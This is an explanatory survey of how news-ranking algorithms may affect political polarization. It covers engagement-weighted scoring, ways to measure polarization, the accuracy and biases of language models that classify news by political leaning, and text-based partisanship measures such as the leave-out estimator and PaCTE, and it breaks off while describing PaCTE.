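# Political polarization and news-ranking systems: detection, mitigation and the case for partisanship-aware models

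## How news is ranked, and what polarization and partisanship-awareness mean

A news-ranking system is software that chooses which articles and posts a person sees, and in what order. Social media feeds, search pages and news apps all contain one, and the part that decides the order is called the *ranker*. Critics say that rankers widen the divide between political camps, either by giving people one side of every story or by ranking content that angers them higher. Language models have changed this dispute because they can estimate a post's political leaning (its position on a left-right or party scale) or its hostility, and a ranker can use those estimates. A designer could use them to make a feed less hostile, but someone promoting a party could use them to make it more hostile.

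### From a pool of posts to a sorted feed

Ranking algorithms differ less across platforms than their owners' secrecy suggests. *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Arvind Narayanan, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023) explains that most of them predict how a user will respond to a post from how similar users responded to similar posts. These responses, called *engagement*, are clicks, likes, replies, shares and viewing time. Platforms predict engagement because they get feedback on it immediately and for every post. Their longer-term aims, such as advertising revenue, give no usable signal about which post to show someone right now.

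A ranking system starts with a fast, rough search for candidate posts, because scoring every post for every visitor would take far too long. X, formerly Twitter, has published much of its code and is the best-documented case. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, traced the version released in 2025 and found that it collects about 1,700 posts when someone opens the "For You" feed. Some come from accounts the person follows, and the system uses models of the person's interests to find the rest. In the newer version that X (2026) documented in May, one neural network turns the user's history into a list of numbers (an *embedding*), a second does the same for each post, and the system retrieves the posts whose numbers best match the user's. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts and posts from blocked accounts.

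For every remaining post, X's model then estimates the probability that the user will take each of 15 actions, from liking or replying to muting the author or reporting the post. Most of these probabilities are tiny. Narayanan notes that people on most platforms engage with fewer than 1% of the posts recommended to them.

The ranker then combines the predictions into one score:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ

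Each p is the predicted probability of one action, and each w is a weight for how much the platform values that action. Reporting a post or blocking its author has a negative weight. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, distinguish the probabilities, which are forecasts, from the weights, which are the platform's judgments. X's system marks down repeated posts by the same author, sorts the candidates by score, and finally filters out spam and violent material.

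Finally, the system uses whatever the user does with the feed as training data for its next round of predictions. By Narayanan's rough calculation, someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years leaves a record of their behavior on over half a million videos. This record is skewed. People pay more attention to posts at the top of the feed, so engineers have to separate how much users like a post from the effect of its position. The record also contains no evidence that anyone would have wanted a post that nobody saw.

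### How a hostile post can come first

In 2023 Twitter became the first major platform to publish its engagement formula, according to Narayanan in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*. A like had a weight of 0.5, a repost 1 and a reply 13.5. Suppose a ranker uses those weights to order three posts. One explains a city's school budget, another reports on flood relief, and the third calls the other party's voters traitors. The table gives invented predictions for 1,000 showings of each post, with the scores multiplied by 1,000 to match.

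| Post | Likes | Reposts | Replies | Score, reply weight 13.5 | Score, reply weight 5 | Score, all weights 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School budget | 8 | 2 | 1 | 19.5 | 11 | 11 |
| Flood relief | 10 | 3 | 1 | 21.5 | 13 | 14 |
| "Traitors" | 4 | 1 | 5 | 70.5 | 28 | 10 |

The hostile post draws the fewest reactions and comes last with equal weights. With the 2023 weights it comes first, with more than three times the score of the next post, because its replies alone contribute 5 × 13.5 = 67.5 points. It would still come first with a reply weight of 5. With the other two weights unchanged, the reply weight would have to fall below 1.25 for the flood report to take the lead. The formula has no term for hostility or party. The post ranks first because people reply to argue with it, and the formula counts angry and grateful replies equally.

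Something like this may have happened at Facebook. Its 2018 formula weighted a reshare 30 times as heavily as a like. In 2020 the company cut that weight to 1.5 but left the weight on comments high, and Narayanan suspects that the change rewarded posts that start arguments. A former social media producer for Fox News described deliberately posting divisive material to get comments. Narayanan's suspicion remains unproven because few internal documents from after the first half of 2020 have become public.

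Replies are not always a bad sign, though. Li and Gao class them as slow, effortful responses, unlike the one-click like or repost. Among posts from the 2024 US election campaign with the same total engagement, they found that replies made up a larger share of engagement for posts linking to high-credibility sites (46.4%) than for those linking to low-credibility sites (33.0%). But credibility doesn't measure hostility, since an accurate post can still be contemptuous.

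Platforms also keep changing the weights. X published its working values in August 2026, and Li and Gao report that the reply weight had fallen to 5.0. Antipov (2026) reports in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, a Russian trade-press article on the release, that copying a post's link counted 40 times as much as a like. By December, according to one user, Mick, who read the code for *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, X had code that labels posts written to attract replies and gives them no credit for the replies they are likely to get. Mick could not confirm that the rule was live because one switch is missing from the public files. If it is live, X has started to correct for the weakness in the example without needing information about anyone's politics.

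### Two kinds of polarization

*Ideological polarization* is the distance between groups in their policy views. If Democrats and Republicans place themselves on a 1-to-7 scale for public health spending, and one party averages 2.5 and the other 5.5, they are 3 points apart on that issue. *Affective polarization* is dislike of the opposing party relative to one's own. Two neighbours can agree on health spending, taxes and schools and still want nothing to do with each other because of how they vote.

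Researchers usually measure affective polarization with the *feeling thermometer*, a survey question that asks people to rate a group from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Someone who gives their own party 75 and the other party 25 has a gap of 50 degrees. Researchers average this gap over many respondents and track whether it grows. In the United States it has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year over the past few decades, according to *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026).

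The gap alone doesn't show how warmly someone rates either party. If the same person later lowers their rating of their own party from 75 to 60 and still rates the other party 25, the gap falls from 50 to 35, although they feel no warmer towards their opponents. Someone who gives ratings of 95 and 45 also has a gap of 50, but feels much warmer towards both parties. A study that reports only the gap therefore doesn't show which rating changed. Stray and colleagues combined the thermometer with questions on social distance, which ask how people would feel about everyday contact with the other side.

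Affective polarization and policy disagreement need not move together. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes an experiment in which news recommenders had no significant overall effect on polarization. Over prolonged use, however, a recommender that served negative-sounding articles increased affective polarization, while one with a balanced tone brought people's policy positions closer. These patterns are weak evidence because the overall result was null, but they suggest that the two kinds of polarization may respond to different changes in a feed.

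The distinction also affects what a ranker should be designed to do. Parties that disagree about policy give voters a choice, and Stray and colleagues treat disagreement as a basic feature of democracy. They worry about hostility between camps, which they link to intolerance, lower trust and, at the extreme, violence. They acknowledge that other scholars find little evidence tying affective polarization to support for violence or undemocratic conduct. A ranker that narrowed the thermometer gap would therefore improve how people feel about each other, but it might not benefit democracy.

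### One-sided content or hostile content

The internet activist Eli Pariser coined the term "filter bubble" around 2010. In his account, a ranker learns what a person likes, shows more of it, and uses the resulting clicks to narrow the selection further. In political news, readers would then see a growing share of *congenial content*, which matches their political leaning. According to the filter-bubble hypothesis, people who rarely see the other side's arguments gradually develop firmer or more extreme views.

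That is two claims. The first is that ranking makes people's reading more one-sided than their own choices would, and the second is that one-sided reading changes what they think or feel. Either could be false. Someone who goes directly to a partisan site every morning reads one-sided news without any ranking system causing it. And a reader may see only news they agree with for a year without changing their views.

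The rival hypothesis attributes polarization mainly to hostility. Posts that express contempt for the other party attract engagement, an engagement-based ranker promotes them, and readers come to dislike the other party more. A balanced feed doesn't prevent this if it consists of insults from both sides. A one-sided feed is not necessarily harmful, since a Democrat who reads only left-leaning explainers on tax policy is in a bubble but sees little hostility.

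Much of the case for this view starts from *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, an audit of Twitter by Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023). They had 806 users rate the posts in their engagement-ranked feed and the latest posts from accounts they followed. The ranked feed contained more animosity towards the users' political opponents, and its political posts left users feeling worse about those opponents. The researchers then assembled a third feed from the posts users said they wanted. It contained less hostility, but possibly more content that agreed with users' political views.

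That last result suggests that both problems may be hard to treat at once. A change that helps if hostility does the damage could hurt if one-sidedness does. Conversely, a ranker that adds posts from the other side may increase hostility by adding that side's most contemptuous posts, which tend to attract the most engagement. Stray and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on Facebook that cut content from like-minded sources and found no effect on polarization. This is evidence against the simplest version of the filter-bubble hypothesis, though it does not by itself establish the rival hypothesis.

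### What a system may know about politics, and what it may do with it

The two hypotheses call for different capabilities, because a system needs some measure of political leaning to correct a one-sided feed but may not need one to demote insults. Discussions of "political" algorithms often fail to distinguish four things a system may do: identify the leaning of content, infer the leaning of users, use either in ranking, and detect hostility without identifying any leaning.

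The easiest way to determine the political leaning of content is a *source label*, which gives every article the leaning of the outlet that published it. The label will be wrong for a conservative column in a liberal newspaper, and it cannot cover a post by a private individual. A language model can instead classify the text itself.

A system can infer users' politics from their behaviour or ask them directly. *Constructing Political Coordinates* (2025) describes a news recommender that infers a reader's biases on each topic from past reading, so the same person can be on the left on one issue and on the right on another. In *How Does Empowering Users with Greater System Control Affect News Filter Bubbles?* (2026), participants filled in a questionnaire on 11 political topics before they saw any news, and the recommender started from their answers. Both systems build a political profile,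 but only the second makes users aware that they are supplying one.

Recording the political leaning of users and articles is a separate decision from using it in ranking. For example, a system could place users and articles on a scale from −1 (left) to 1 (right) and add λ × d to each article's score, where d is the distance between the article and the user. For a user at 0.6, an article at 0.5 has a distance of 0.1 and an article at −0.4 has a distance of 1. A positive λ raises the score of the more distant article most, while a negative λ lowers it most and makes the feed more congenial to the user. The data and code are otherwise identical. If λ is zero, the system still holds the leanings but ranks without them, roughly like a company that records leaning only to audit its own feed. All three settings qualify as a *partisanship-aware model*, which is any model that represents the political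 leaning of content or users, whether or not it acts on it.

Detecting hostility doesn't require placing a post's author on a political scale. One ranker that Stray and colleagues tested moved posts down for qualities such as insults, attacks on identity and moral outrage, which a classifier can score from the post alone. Another favoured posts that a language model predicted both the average Republican and the average Democrat would value. This is a form of *bridging*, and it does depend on an estimate of what supporters of each party value.

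### Leaning without a label

A ranker can learn users' political leanings even without political labels. X says it has removed every hand-engineered feature from its system, so that the model learns relevance from each user's engagement history. But political leaning affects what people engage with. Suppose thousands of users like posts by the same few senators and hide posts by the same few columnists. A model that groups those users together will predict their next like better than one that does not, so training pushes it towards the grouping.

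Some Netflix users complained that the company seemed to choose film thumbnails based on their race, and Netflix replied that it does not ask users for their race. Narayanan argues that both can be true, because viewing habits reflect race closely enough for an algorithm to reconstruct something like the category from behaviour alone. *Bridging Systems* (2023) likewise notes that social media embeddings summarise a user's past behaviour and, by implication, the user's opinions and worldview.

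*Quantifying the Echo Chamber Effect* (2023) tested the idea. Its model built embeddings of social media users without any political labels, and the researchers estimated each user's ideology from the distances between embeddings. They compared these estimates with scores derived from AllSides, which rates the political leaning of American news outlets. The model did about as well as a method trained with some labels.

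A model can also pick up an article's political leaning from its wording. An American article that says "death tax" probably comes from the right, while one that says "estate tax" is more likely to come from the centre or left. A model that reads text can learn thousands of such patterns even if it is trained only to predict clicks.

This makes slant harder to find from outside. Gregor Wiedemann, a researcher at a media institute in Hamburg, argues in Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* that earlier versions of X's code openly contained measurements favouring Republican over Democratic posts, whereas any such preference in the newer system would be inside the trained model. This is an expert's opinion, not a measurement, and the published files could hardly settle it. Even in the older code, Bekavac and Mayer found 13 points where the running system depends on a model, service,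 list or setting that X did not release. The parts that filter and rank posts were among the hardest to inspect.

Even if a model could infer political leaning, it would also remain unclear how much that leaning affects the order of a real feed. Simulations and offline tests can check whether a ranker tracks leaning without being designed to, but the people running them need their own political labels to compare with its output.

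## Tests of whether models can recognise political leaning in news

Most political labels that researchers use come from organisations that rate news outlets. AllSides places each American outlet on a five-point scale from left to right. It combines blind surveys, in which people judge content without knowing who published it, with editors' reviews and public feedback. Media Bias/Fact Check judges outlets on 16 policy areas, such as abortion, taxes and immigration. Both sites have political critics, but their ratings let researchers label thousands of articles by source without reading them.

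To build a leaning classifier, developers usually start with a language model that has already learned general patterns of English. They train it on thousands of articles labelled left, centre or right, adjusting it until its predictions match the labels as often as possible. Then they measure its accuracy on articles they held back. These can come from the same outlets as the training articles or from outlets absent from the training data, and the choice greatly affects the measured accuracy.

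### An article that contradicts its outlet

AllSides also rates some articles individually. *We Can Detect Your Bias* (Baly, Da San Martino and colleagues, 2020) turned those ratings into a dataset of 34,737 articles from 73 outlets, which many later studies use. An article's label differed from its outlet's in only 1,080 cases (3.11%).

Volf and Simko (2025), in *Political Leaning and Politicalness Classification of Texts*, consider a 3.1% error rate acceptable for source labels. That may be true for training data, but it also means that a lookup table of outlet ratings would score 96.9% on this dataset without reading any articles. A high score therefore can't show whether a model has detected an article's politics or just recognised the publisher.

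The figure may also be too low for news in general, because AllSides selects articles to represent the left, centre and right of a story. Television looks much less uniform. In *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news*, Dutta, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to score segments of US television news from 0 (strongly liberal) to 100 (strongly conservative). They then trained a smaller model on those scores to rate 408,464 episodes. On Fox News, *Hannity* averaged 84.6 and *Special Report With Bret Baier* 68.1. Only about 30% of CNN's episodes fell on the liberal side, so a source label of "left" would be wrong for most of them.

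Labelling an article by its outlet's political leaning can give the wrong result. In spring 2020, AllSides set three pieces about reopening after the coronavirus lockdown side by side. Its choice from the right was a column by Marc Thiessen headlined "The covid-19 lockdown has served its purpose. It's time to end it." Thiessen is a conservative, but he writes for *The Washington Post*, which AllSides rated as leaning left.

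| Method | Answer | Against the source label (left) | Against the article label (right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the outlet | Left | Correct | Wrong |
| Recognise the *Post*'s house style | Left | Correct | Wrong |
| Follow the argument | Right | Wrong | Correct |

If the test uses source labels, the only method that gets the column right loses a point for it.

This mistake would affect what a ranker shows readers. Suppose that, on the scale from −1 (left) to 1 (right) used earlier, the source label puts the column at −0.5 although its text belongs at 0.7. For a conservative reader at 0.6, the calculated distance would be 1.1 instead of 0.1, so a ranker that promotes distant articles would offer this reader a conservative column as an opposing view. For a liberal reader at −0.6, the calculated distance would be 0.1 instead of 1.3, and the ranker would hold the column back when it should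 promote it.

### Familiar and unfamiliar outlets

Baly and colleagues measured how much a classifier relies on knowing the outlet. They trained two versions of BERT, a Google language model from 2018, and tested both on the same 1,200 articles from 12 outlets. The version whose training data included other articles from those outlets classified 79.83% of the test articles correctly. The version trained without any articles from them classified 36.75% correctly, which is lower than the 41.67% that would result from giving every article the most common label.

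The researchers had already deleted authors' and outlets' names from the text, so BERT must have found subtler clues to the publisher. When they trained it to name the publisher instead, it picked the right one out of 73 for 80.12% of articles.

They tried two ways of discouraging this. The first adds a classifier trained to identify the outlet from BERT's internal representation of the article, and training changes the representation to make that harder. Accuracy on unfamiliar outlets rose to 46.22%. The second trains on articles in threes. It moves the representations of two articles closer together if they share a leaning but come from different outlets, and pushes away a third that comes from the same outlet as one of them but has a different leaning. That raised accuracy to 51.41%.

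Putting outlet information back in produced a larger gain. The researchers collected the profile descriptions of up to 1,000 Twitter followers of each outlet. These descriptions gave 62.69% without any article text, and 72.00% when added to the model trained on threes. This is a sensible way to rate an outlet nobody has rated yet, but it does little for a case like Thiessen's column, since the *Post*'s followers are the same whoever wrote the piece.

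### How one borrowed sentence changes the answer

Chun, Choi and Kwon (2025), in *Political Bias Prediction Models Focus on Source Cues, Not Semantics*, looked for the traces themselves. They removed duplicates and articles of extreme length from the Baly dataset, which left 27,327 articles. They describe the labels as outlet labels, whereas Baly and colleagues say AllSides labelled each article, but the two overlap by 97%, so the difference hardly matters here. They trained six text models to predict leaning and tested them on other articles from the same outlets. The best was RoBERTa, a refined version of BERT, with an accuracy of 0.87.

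The researchers then froze each model, so that its representation of an article could no longer change, and trained only a new final layer to identify the outlet. Any success had to come from information the model had picked up while learning to predict leaning. RoBERTa identified the outlet with an accuracy of 0.78, and even the weakest of the six models reached 0.54.

This shows that the information is there, but a model might store it without using it. To check, the researchers first identified each outlet's telltale sentences. They trained a separate model to identify outlets, then repeatedly deleted the sentence that contributed most to its answer until it gave the correct outlet a probability below 10%. Some of the deleted sentences were boilerplate, such as *Politico*'s "You can unsubscribe at any time." Others followed a template, like the city name that opens many *USA Today* stories.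 The rest had distinctive stylistic features, including the double dashes common on Fox News and the use of "Mr." in both *The New York Times* and *The Washington Times*, which have opposing political leanings.

The researchers placed one such sentence at the top of articles from outlets with a different leaning, using 500 articles for each sentence. A note about unsubscribing should not affect a model that relies on the article's argument. RoBERTa changed its answer 83% of the time when the sentence was boilerplate or a template from *Politico*, but only 12% of the time when it was from *The Hill*. Averaged across outlets and types of cue, BERT changed its answer 62% of the time and RoBERTa 57%.

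Those averages overstate the effect of a typical sentence, because Chun and colleagues counted only the most effective half of the boilerplate and template sentences and the most effective 5% of the stylistic ones. Even so, a classifier is a poor basis for ranking if one line of newsletter text can change its output. A publisher who learned which line worked could add it on purpose.

Their remedy is a model that chooses which sentences to read. A selector scores every sentence and keeps the 40% that look most useful for predicting leaning. A second predictor tries to identify the outlet, and training lowers the score of any sentence that helps it. Boilerplate and templates changed this model's answer only 2% to 6% of the time, and stylistic cues changed it 11% to 18% of the time. Accuracy at identifying the outlet from the frozen model fell to 0.45. The second-classifier method from 2020,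 used alone, was less thorough, and stylistic cues from *USA Today* still changed its answer 91% of the time.

Suppressing cues to an article's publisher lowered the model's accuracy on political leaning to 67.6%. A standard model of the same basic design scored 83%, so roughly 15 points of its score seem to have come from recognising publishers. That estimate is loose because some of the suppressed cues may carry real political information, as the researchers acknowledge. They also tested on familiar outlets, so it is unclear how the new model would perform on unfamiliar ones.

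### Rating an outlet is easier than rating an article

In a newer approach, researchers ask a large language model about the outlet directly. In *Profiling News Media for Factuality and Bias Using LLMs*, Mujahid, Azizov and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-3.5 an outlet's web address and asked where the outlet stood on each of the 16 policy areas that Media Bias/Fact Check uses, with that site's definitions of left and right. They then trained BERT on the answers, and its predictions matched the site's left, centre or right rating for 93.5% of outlets. When they trained BERT on answers to their own questions instead, it reached 88.1%, and only 70% with five categories rather than three.

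When researchers gave Meta's Llama 3 70B only an outlet's name, it identified the outlet's political leaning correctly 87.4% of the time. When they kept the name but added summaries of five recent articles, then took a majority vote of the five resulting verdicts, accuracy dropped to 75%. The articles did help the model judge whether an outlet was factually reliable. The same model had written the summaries and may have removed some of the articles' slant. But the simplest explanation is that the model had learned the outlets' reputations, and perhaps the published ratings themselves, from its training text.

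Judging political leaning by an outlet's reputation works for well-known outlets, but Mujahid and colleagues found more errors for less popular outlets and for those outside the United States. The method therefore adds little to a ranking system when existing ratings already cover an outlet, and it is weakest for outlets without ratings.

### Large language models and single articles

Recent models do badly when they have to label the article itself. In *Left, Right, or Center?*, Kennedy, Parker and colleagues (2026) gave nine models the headlines and text of 12,000 articles from the Baly dataset, split equally between left, centre and right. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest accuracy, 0.480, followed by OpenAI's GPT-5 with 0.475. Random guessing would give 0.333. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was therefore (0.480 − 0.333) / (1 − 0.333),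 or about 0.22, for Claude. It was 0.003 for Ministral 3, a small open model.

The commercial models erred mostly by calling too many articles "centre". Kennedy and colleagues suspect that safety training has made the models cautious about politics. That is plausible, but the labelling could also explain the errors. An ordinary report on a budget vote may be labelled "left" because it appeared in a left-leaning outlet, even if nothing in its wording leans either way. A model that answers "centre" is then marked wrong for a defensible answer. If so, the stronger models released since would gain less on these tests than expected, because some of the measured errors come from the labels.

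Dutta and colleagues avoided this difficulty by comparing GPT-4o's television scores with those of trained human raters, and they report high agreement. Some of the contrast with Claude's kappa of 0.22 probably comes from the measure. Scoring 45 when a person scored 52 is a small error on a scale from 0 to 100, while answering "left" instead of "centre" counts as a complete miss. The contrast may also arise because cable hosts are more openly partisan than most newspaper reporters. Still, the result is good evidence that language models can recognise at least some partisanship.

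Models may nonetheless classify political leaning too crudely. *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?* (Chatterjee, 2026) examined which features push a label left or right. Measured against AllSides's expert labels, GPT-4o-mini scored a modest 50 out of 100 and Llama 3.3 70B scored 55 on macro-F1, an accuracy measure that gives each category equal weight. Chatterjee then used 9,830 articles to estimate how much a more positive tone towards a topic shifts an article's label. Left was coded as 0, centre as 1 and right as 2. Going from fairly negative to fairly positive coverage of Donald Trump moved the experts' labels 0.135 to the right, an effect just short of statistical significance. The same change moved GPT-4o-mini's labels 0.255 to the right and Llama's 0.316.

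Both models treated praise of Trump as a stronger sign of a right-wing article than the experts did, so they would probably misclassify a conservative article that attacks him. Further training of GPT-4o-mini on AllSides labels reduced this effect to 0.158 and raised the model's score to 72, but such training may also teach it outlet cues, as it did with the older models. The estimates are observational, and Llama rated tone for the whole study, so the exact ratios are less reliable than the general pattern.

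Human reviewers are not an independent check on a model if they read its reasoning first. In *The Explanation Makes Sense* (Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues, 2026), 124 people classified articles before and after seeing GPT-4's label and explanation. They became more confident whether or not GPT-4's label matched the publisher's. Their odds of switching their answer were about three times as high with a detailed explanation as with a brief one.

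Models can also introduce slant when they rewrite news, as in apps that show summaries. Kennedy and colleagues asked their nine models for left-leaning, right-leaning, centrist and faithful summaries of 1,000 articles, and had Google's Gemini 3 Pro label the results. xAI's Grok 4 followed the political instructions best, with 95% of its left-leaning summaries and 83% of its right-leaning ones getting the intended label, compared with 85% and 61% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Most of the summaries that missed their intended label were labelled "centre", and most models did worse on right-leaning summaries. Even Grok's faithful summaries kept the original article's label only 44% of the time. However, Gemini's labels often differed from the AllSides labels on full articles too, so much of the mismatch may come from Gemini's labelling.

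### Articles without politics, and politics without left and right

A leaning classifier assigns a leaning to every article, even a football report. Volf and Simko found this problem in a published collection of news articles that took its left, centre or right labels from the articles' outlets. A separate model that detects political texts classed about two thirds of the collection as non-political, and most of the examples the researchers read from that group were indeed non-political. A model trained on the collection would have learned to treat non-political stories from some outlets as left-wing and those from others as right-wing.

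Filtering out non-political articles first is the easier task. On a mixed test drawn from 30 datasets, the best existing model, Political DEBATE, correctly separated political from non-political texts 90.4% of the time. It missed political texts more often than it wrongly flagged non-political ones. Large language models can make the opposite error. *Beyond the Link* (2025) compared several models with human coders on news from around the world and found that Llama labelled too much as political, whether it had the full text or only the web address. A ranking system that relies on such a filter makes no political adjustment to the political articles it misses, and wrongly applies one to non-political articles, such as recipes, that it flags. The usual definition of "political" covers only an article's topic, so a neutral explanation of how a bill becomes law counts as political even though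 it takes no side.

Models also judge political leaning less accurately on kinds of text they weren't trained on. Volf and Simko trained models on nine datasets of articles, tweets, podcast descriptions and party statements, and tested them on a tenth. The best model in this test averaged 75.4 out of 100 on familiar datasets and 66.2 on the one left out. Models trained on a single dataset did far worse on the others. After training on 2,000 podcast descriptions, BERT scored 99.5 on podcast descriptions but 43.4 on everything else, no better than tossing a coin. It had probably learned each show's stock phrases.

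All of that material was American and in English. In the United States, "left" largely means liberal and Democratic, and "right" means conservative and Republican. A party that supports both high welfare spending and strict immigration limits has no obvious place on that scale, and neither does an article that backs one side on taxes and the other on policing.

Some conflicts need different categories. *Bridging Human and Model Perspectives* (Banik, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) used about 15,000 headlines and Facebook posts about Israel and Palestine, in five languages with English translations. Three researchers sorted them into seven categories, including bias against Israel, against Palestine, against both and against outside actors such as the United States. The researchers agreed with one another fairly well (kappa 0.65 to 0.68). GPT-5's agreement with their final labels was 0.338 when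 the prompt only named the categories, and higher when the prompt defined them.

Here people had labelled each post, so outlet labels can't explain the gap. Banik and colleagues trace many of the models' errors to two problems. The models relied on positive or negative words about a group without regard to context, and they confused the views of people quoted in a post with those of its author. The second problem is serious in news, where a fair report of a politician's speech may consist largely of partisan quotations. RoBERTa reached an accuracy of 0.772 after training on the human labels, which suggests that training on local examples helps more than using a general-purpose model.

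### Whether a model's own politics changes its labels

Language models have political leanings that can affect how they judge content, as Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) showed in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*. They continued RoBERTa's training on left-leaning or right-leaning news or Reddit posts, then measured the change in its political leaning with a questionnaire of 62 political statements. Left-leaning Reddit posts moved the model from 2.97 to −3.03 on a social scale that runs from −10 (liberal) to 10 (conservative), although most of the shifts were much smaller. They then trained every version on the same examples of hate speech and misinformation.

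Overall accuracy barely changed, but the errors affected different groups. On hate speech against Black people, the version trained on left-leaning Reddit scored 89.84 and the one trained on right-leaning Reddit 88.03, while on hate speech against white people they scored 85.13 and 86.86. The left-leaning versions were also stricter with misinformation from right-leaning outlets and more lenient with CNN and *The New York Times*, and the right-leaning versions did the opposite. These differences are a few points at most, in a model from 2019, but they mean that a ranker that demotes hostile posts could treat the two sides unequally even without any data on party. Combining the partisan versions worked better than any single one, raising accuracy on misinformation from 88.61% to 90.88%.

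The evidence on current models is more reassuring about broad patterns than about individual labels. Dutta and colleagues repeated their main analyses on a random part of their data with four more models of differing political leanings, and the findings held. Kennedy and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 tended to place articles further right than AllSides did. They read this as a left-wing bias, presumably because a model whose own centre lies to the left would label more of the news right-wing. They also found that the commercial models, apart from DeepSeek, largely agreed with one another. Models that share a tilt will make the same mistakes, so agreement among five of them is weaker evidence than agreement among five models with independent errors.

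This matters for one of the main television findings, that Fox News is further from the neutral score of 50 than MSNBC is. If every model placed the centre somewhat too far to the left, the scores would overstate Fox's distance from it and understate MSNBC's. Comparing the scores with human ratings guards against this error better than checking whether the models agree with each other.

The effect of a uniform tilt on a feed depends on how the ranker gets users' positions. If a model labels every article 0.2 too far right and the ranker infers each user's position from the articles they read, users and articles shift by the same amount and the distance between them stays the same. If users state their politics in a questionnaire, only the articles shift. The ranker would then treat an article whose true position is −0.2 as a perfect match for a reader at 0, and a centrist article as leaning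 right.

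## Measures of polarization in news text and in what people are shown

A leaning label places one article on a scale, but measuring polarization requires comparing groups of articles. Researchers may compare how liberal and conservative outlets write about the same subject, or what a ranker puts near the top of a list with the other articles it could have put there. People call a large difference in either comparison "polarization", although neither involves surveying readers.

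### Guessing a speaker's party from one phrase

The economists Gentzkow, Shapiro and Taddy (2019) developed the best-known text measure of partisanship in *Measuring Group Differences in High-Dimensional Choices*, a study of speeches in the US Congress. The measure uses a hypothetical observer who knows how often each party uses every phrase and initially considers a speaker equally likely to belong to either party. The observer then hears one phrase, drawn at random from that speaker's speeches. Partisanship is the average probability the observer then assigns to the speaker's true party. It is 0.5 if the parties use each phrase equally often and 1 if they have no phrases in common.

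Suppose politicians only ever use two phrases. Republicans say "death tax" 80% of the time and "estate tax" 20% of the time, and Democrats do the reverse. When the observer hears "death tax", the probability that the speaker is a Republican is 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2) = 0.8. When the observer hears "estate tax", it is 0.2. If the speaker is a Republican, the observer therefore assigns the correct party an average probability of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. The result is the same for a Democrat, so partisanship is 0.68.

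The congressional data for 1873 to 2016 contain 508,352 different two-word phrases, many of which come up only a handful of times in a session. If a senator mentions a local creek three times and nobody from the other party mentions it, a naive calculation treats the creek as a perfect indicator of party. Thousands of such coincidences inflate the estimate of partisanship. When Gentzkow and colleagues reassigned the speakers' parties at random, which makes the true value exactly 0.5, the naive estimate was still far too high. It also wrongly made language look much more partisan in the distant past.

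Their *leave-out estimator* removes most of this error by never using a speaker's own words as evidence about that speaker:

π = ½ × (average over Republicans of qᵢ · ρ₋ᵢ) + ½ × (average over Democrats of qᵢ · (1 − ρ₋ᵢ))

Here qᵢ lists each phrase's share of person i's speech. For each phrase, ρ₋ᵢ lists the probability that someone who uses it is a Republican, calculated from everyone except person i. The dot means multiplying the two lists phrase by phrase and adding the results. Phrases that only one person uses drop out, so the creek no longer counts if nobody else mentions it. When parties are assigned at random, this estimator stays close to 0.5 in every session.

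The corrected estimates show a very different history, in which partisanship was low and fairly flat for more than a century and then rose steeply from the early 1990s. The main figures come from a second, more elaborate estimator that also adjusts for characteristics such as a speaker's state and gender. It implies that someone who heard a one-minute speech, about 33 phrases, would have assigned a probability of 0.54 to the speaker's true party in the 1870s, 0.57 around 1990 and 0.73 by 2008. Most of the increase came from how the parties talked about a topic rather than which topics they raised.

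In *Analyzing Polarization in Social Media*, Demszky, Garg and colleagues (2019) applied the leave-out estimator to 4.4 million tweets about 21 mass shootings, inferring each user's party from the politicians they followed. The values for a single phrase ranged from 0.517 to 0.547, compared with about 0.53 for Congress in recent years on the same measure. These differences look small but are large, because a reader who sees many words can combine many weak clues.

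The same researchers separated choice of topic from choice of words. They first ran the estimator on the words within each topic, then replaced every tweet with the name of its topic and ran it again. For most shootings, a user's party was easier to infer from the words than from the topic. Tweets about the shooter's identity and ideology were the most partisan (0.55), followed by those about laws and policy (0.54), while tweets that passed on news scored 0.51. Users from the two parties differed partly in whom they called a "terrorist" or "crazy".

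Counting phrases can't distinguish a column that mocks the term "death tax" from one that uses it in earnest, so both look equally Republican. It is less clear how much this matters in practice. Dutta and colleagues measured how easily the wording of 224 cable news segments could be told apart from that of broadcast news. This measure had a correlation of 0.82 with human ratings of partisanship, compared with 0.93 for their language-model score on the same segments. Word choice alone therefore tracks human ratings fairly closely on American cable news, where hosts usually make their views plain.

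### How PaCTE compares outlets topic by topic

An editor or a ranking system may need to identify the subjects that divide the press most this week, which a single figure for all speech can't show. *Detecting Polarized Topics Using Partisanship-aware Contextualized Topic Embeddings* (He, Mokhberian and colleagues, 2021) presents a method for this called PaCTE. Kristina Lerman, one of the researchers, suggested in an article by the USC Viterbi School of Engineering that PaCTE could help to reduce polarization.

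PaCTE begins with a topic model, which finds groups of words that tend to occur together. One topic in coverage of the pandemic might consist of "mask", "face", "wear" and "cover". The model then estimates how much of each article belongs to each topic.

Next, the researchers fine-tune a language model to classify articles as coming from liberal or conservative outlets, using outlet labels of the kind the previous section criticised. This step makes the model "partisanship-aware". An ordinary language model represents two articles about masks by similar lists of numbers because they share a topic. Fine-tuning changes those numbers so that they also reflect whatever separates the two groups of outlets.

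For each outlet and topic, PaCTE takes ten articles and averages the model's representations of the topic in them. The result is one vector for, say, masks in a liberal outlet and another for masks in a conservative outlet. The polarization score depends on the angle between the two:

score = 0.5 × (1 − cosine similarity)

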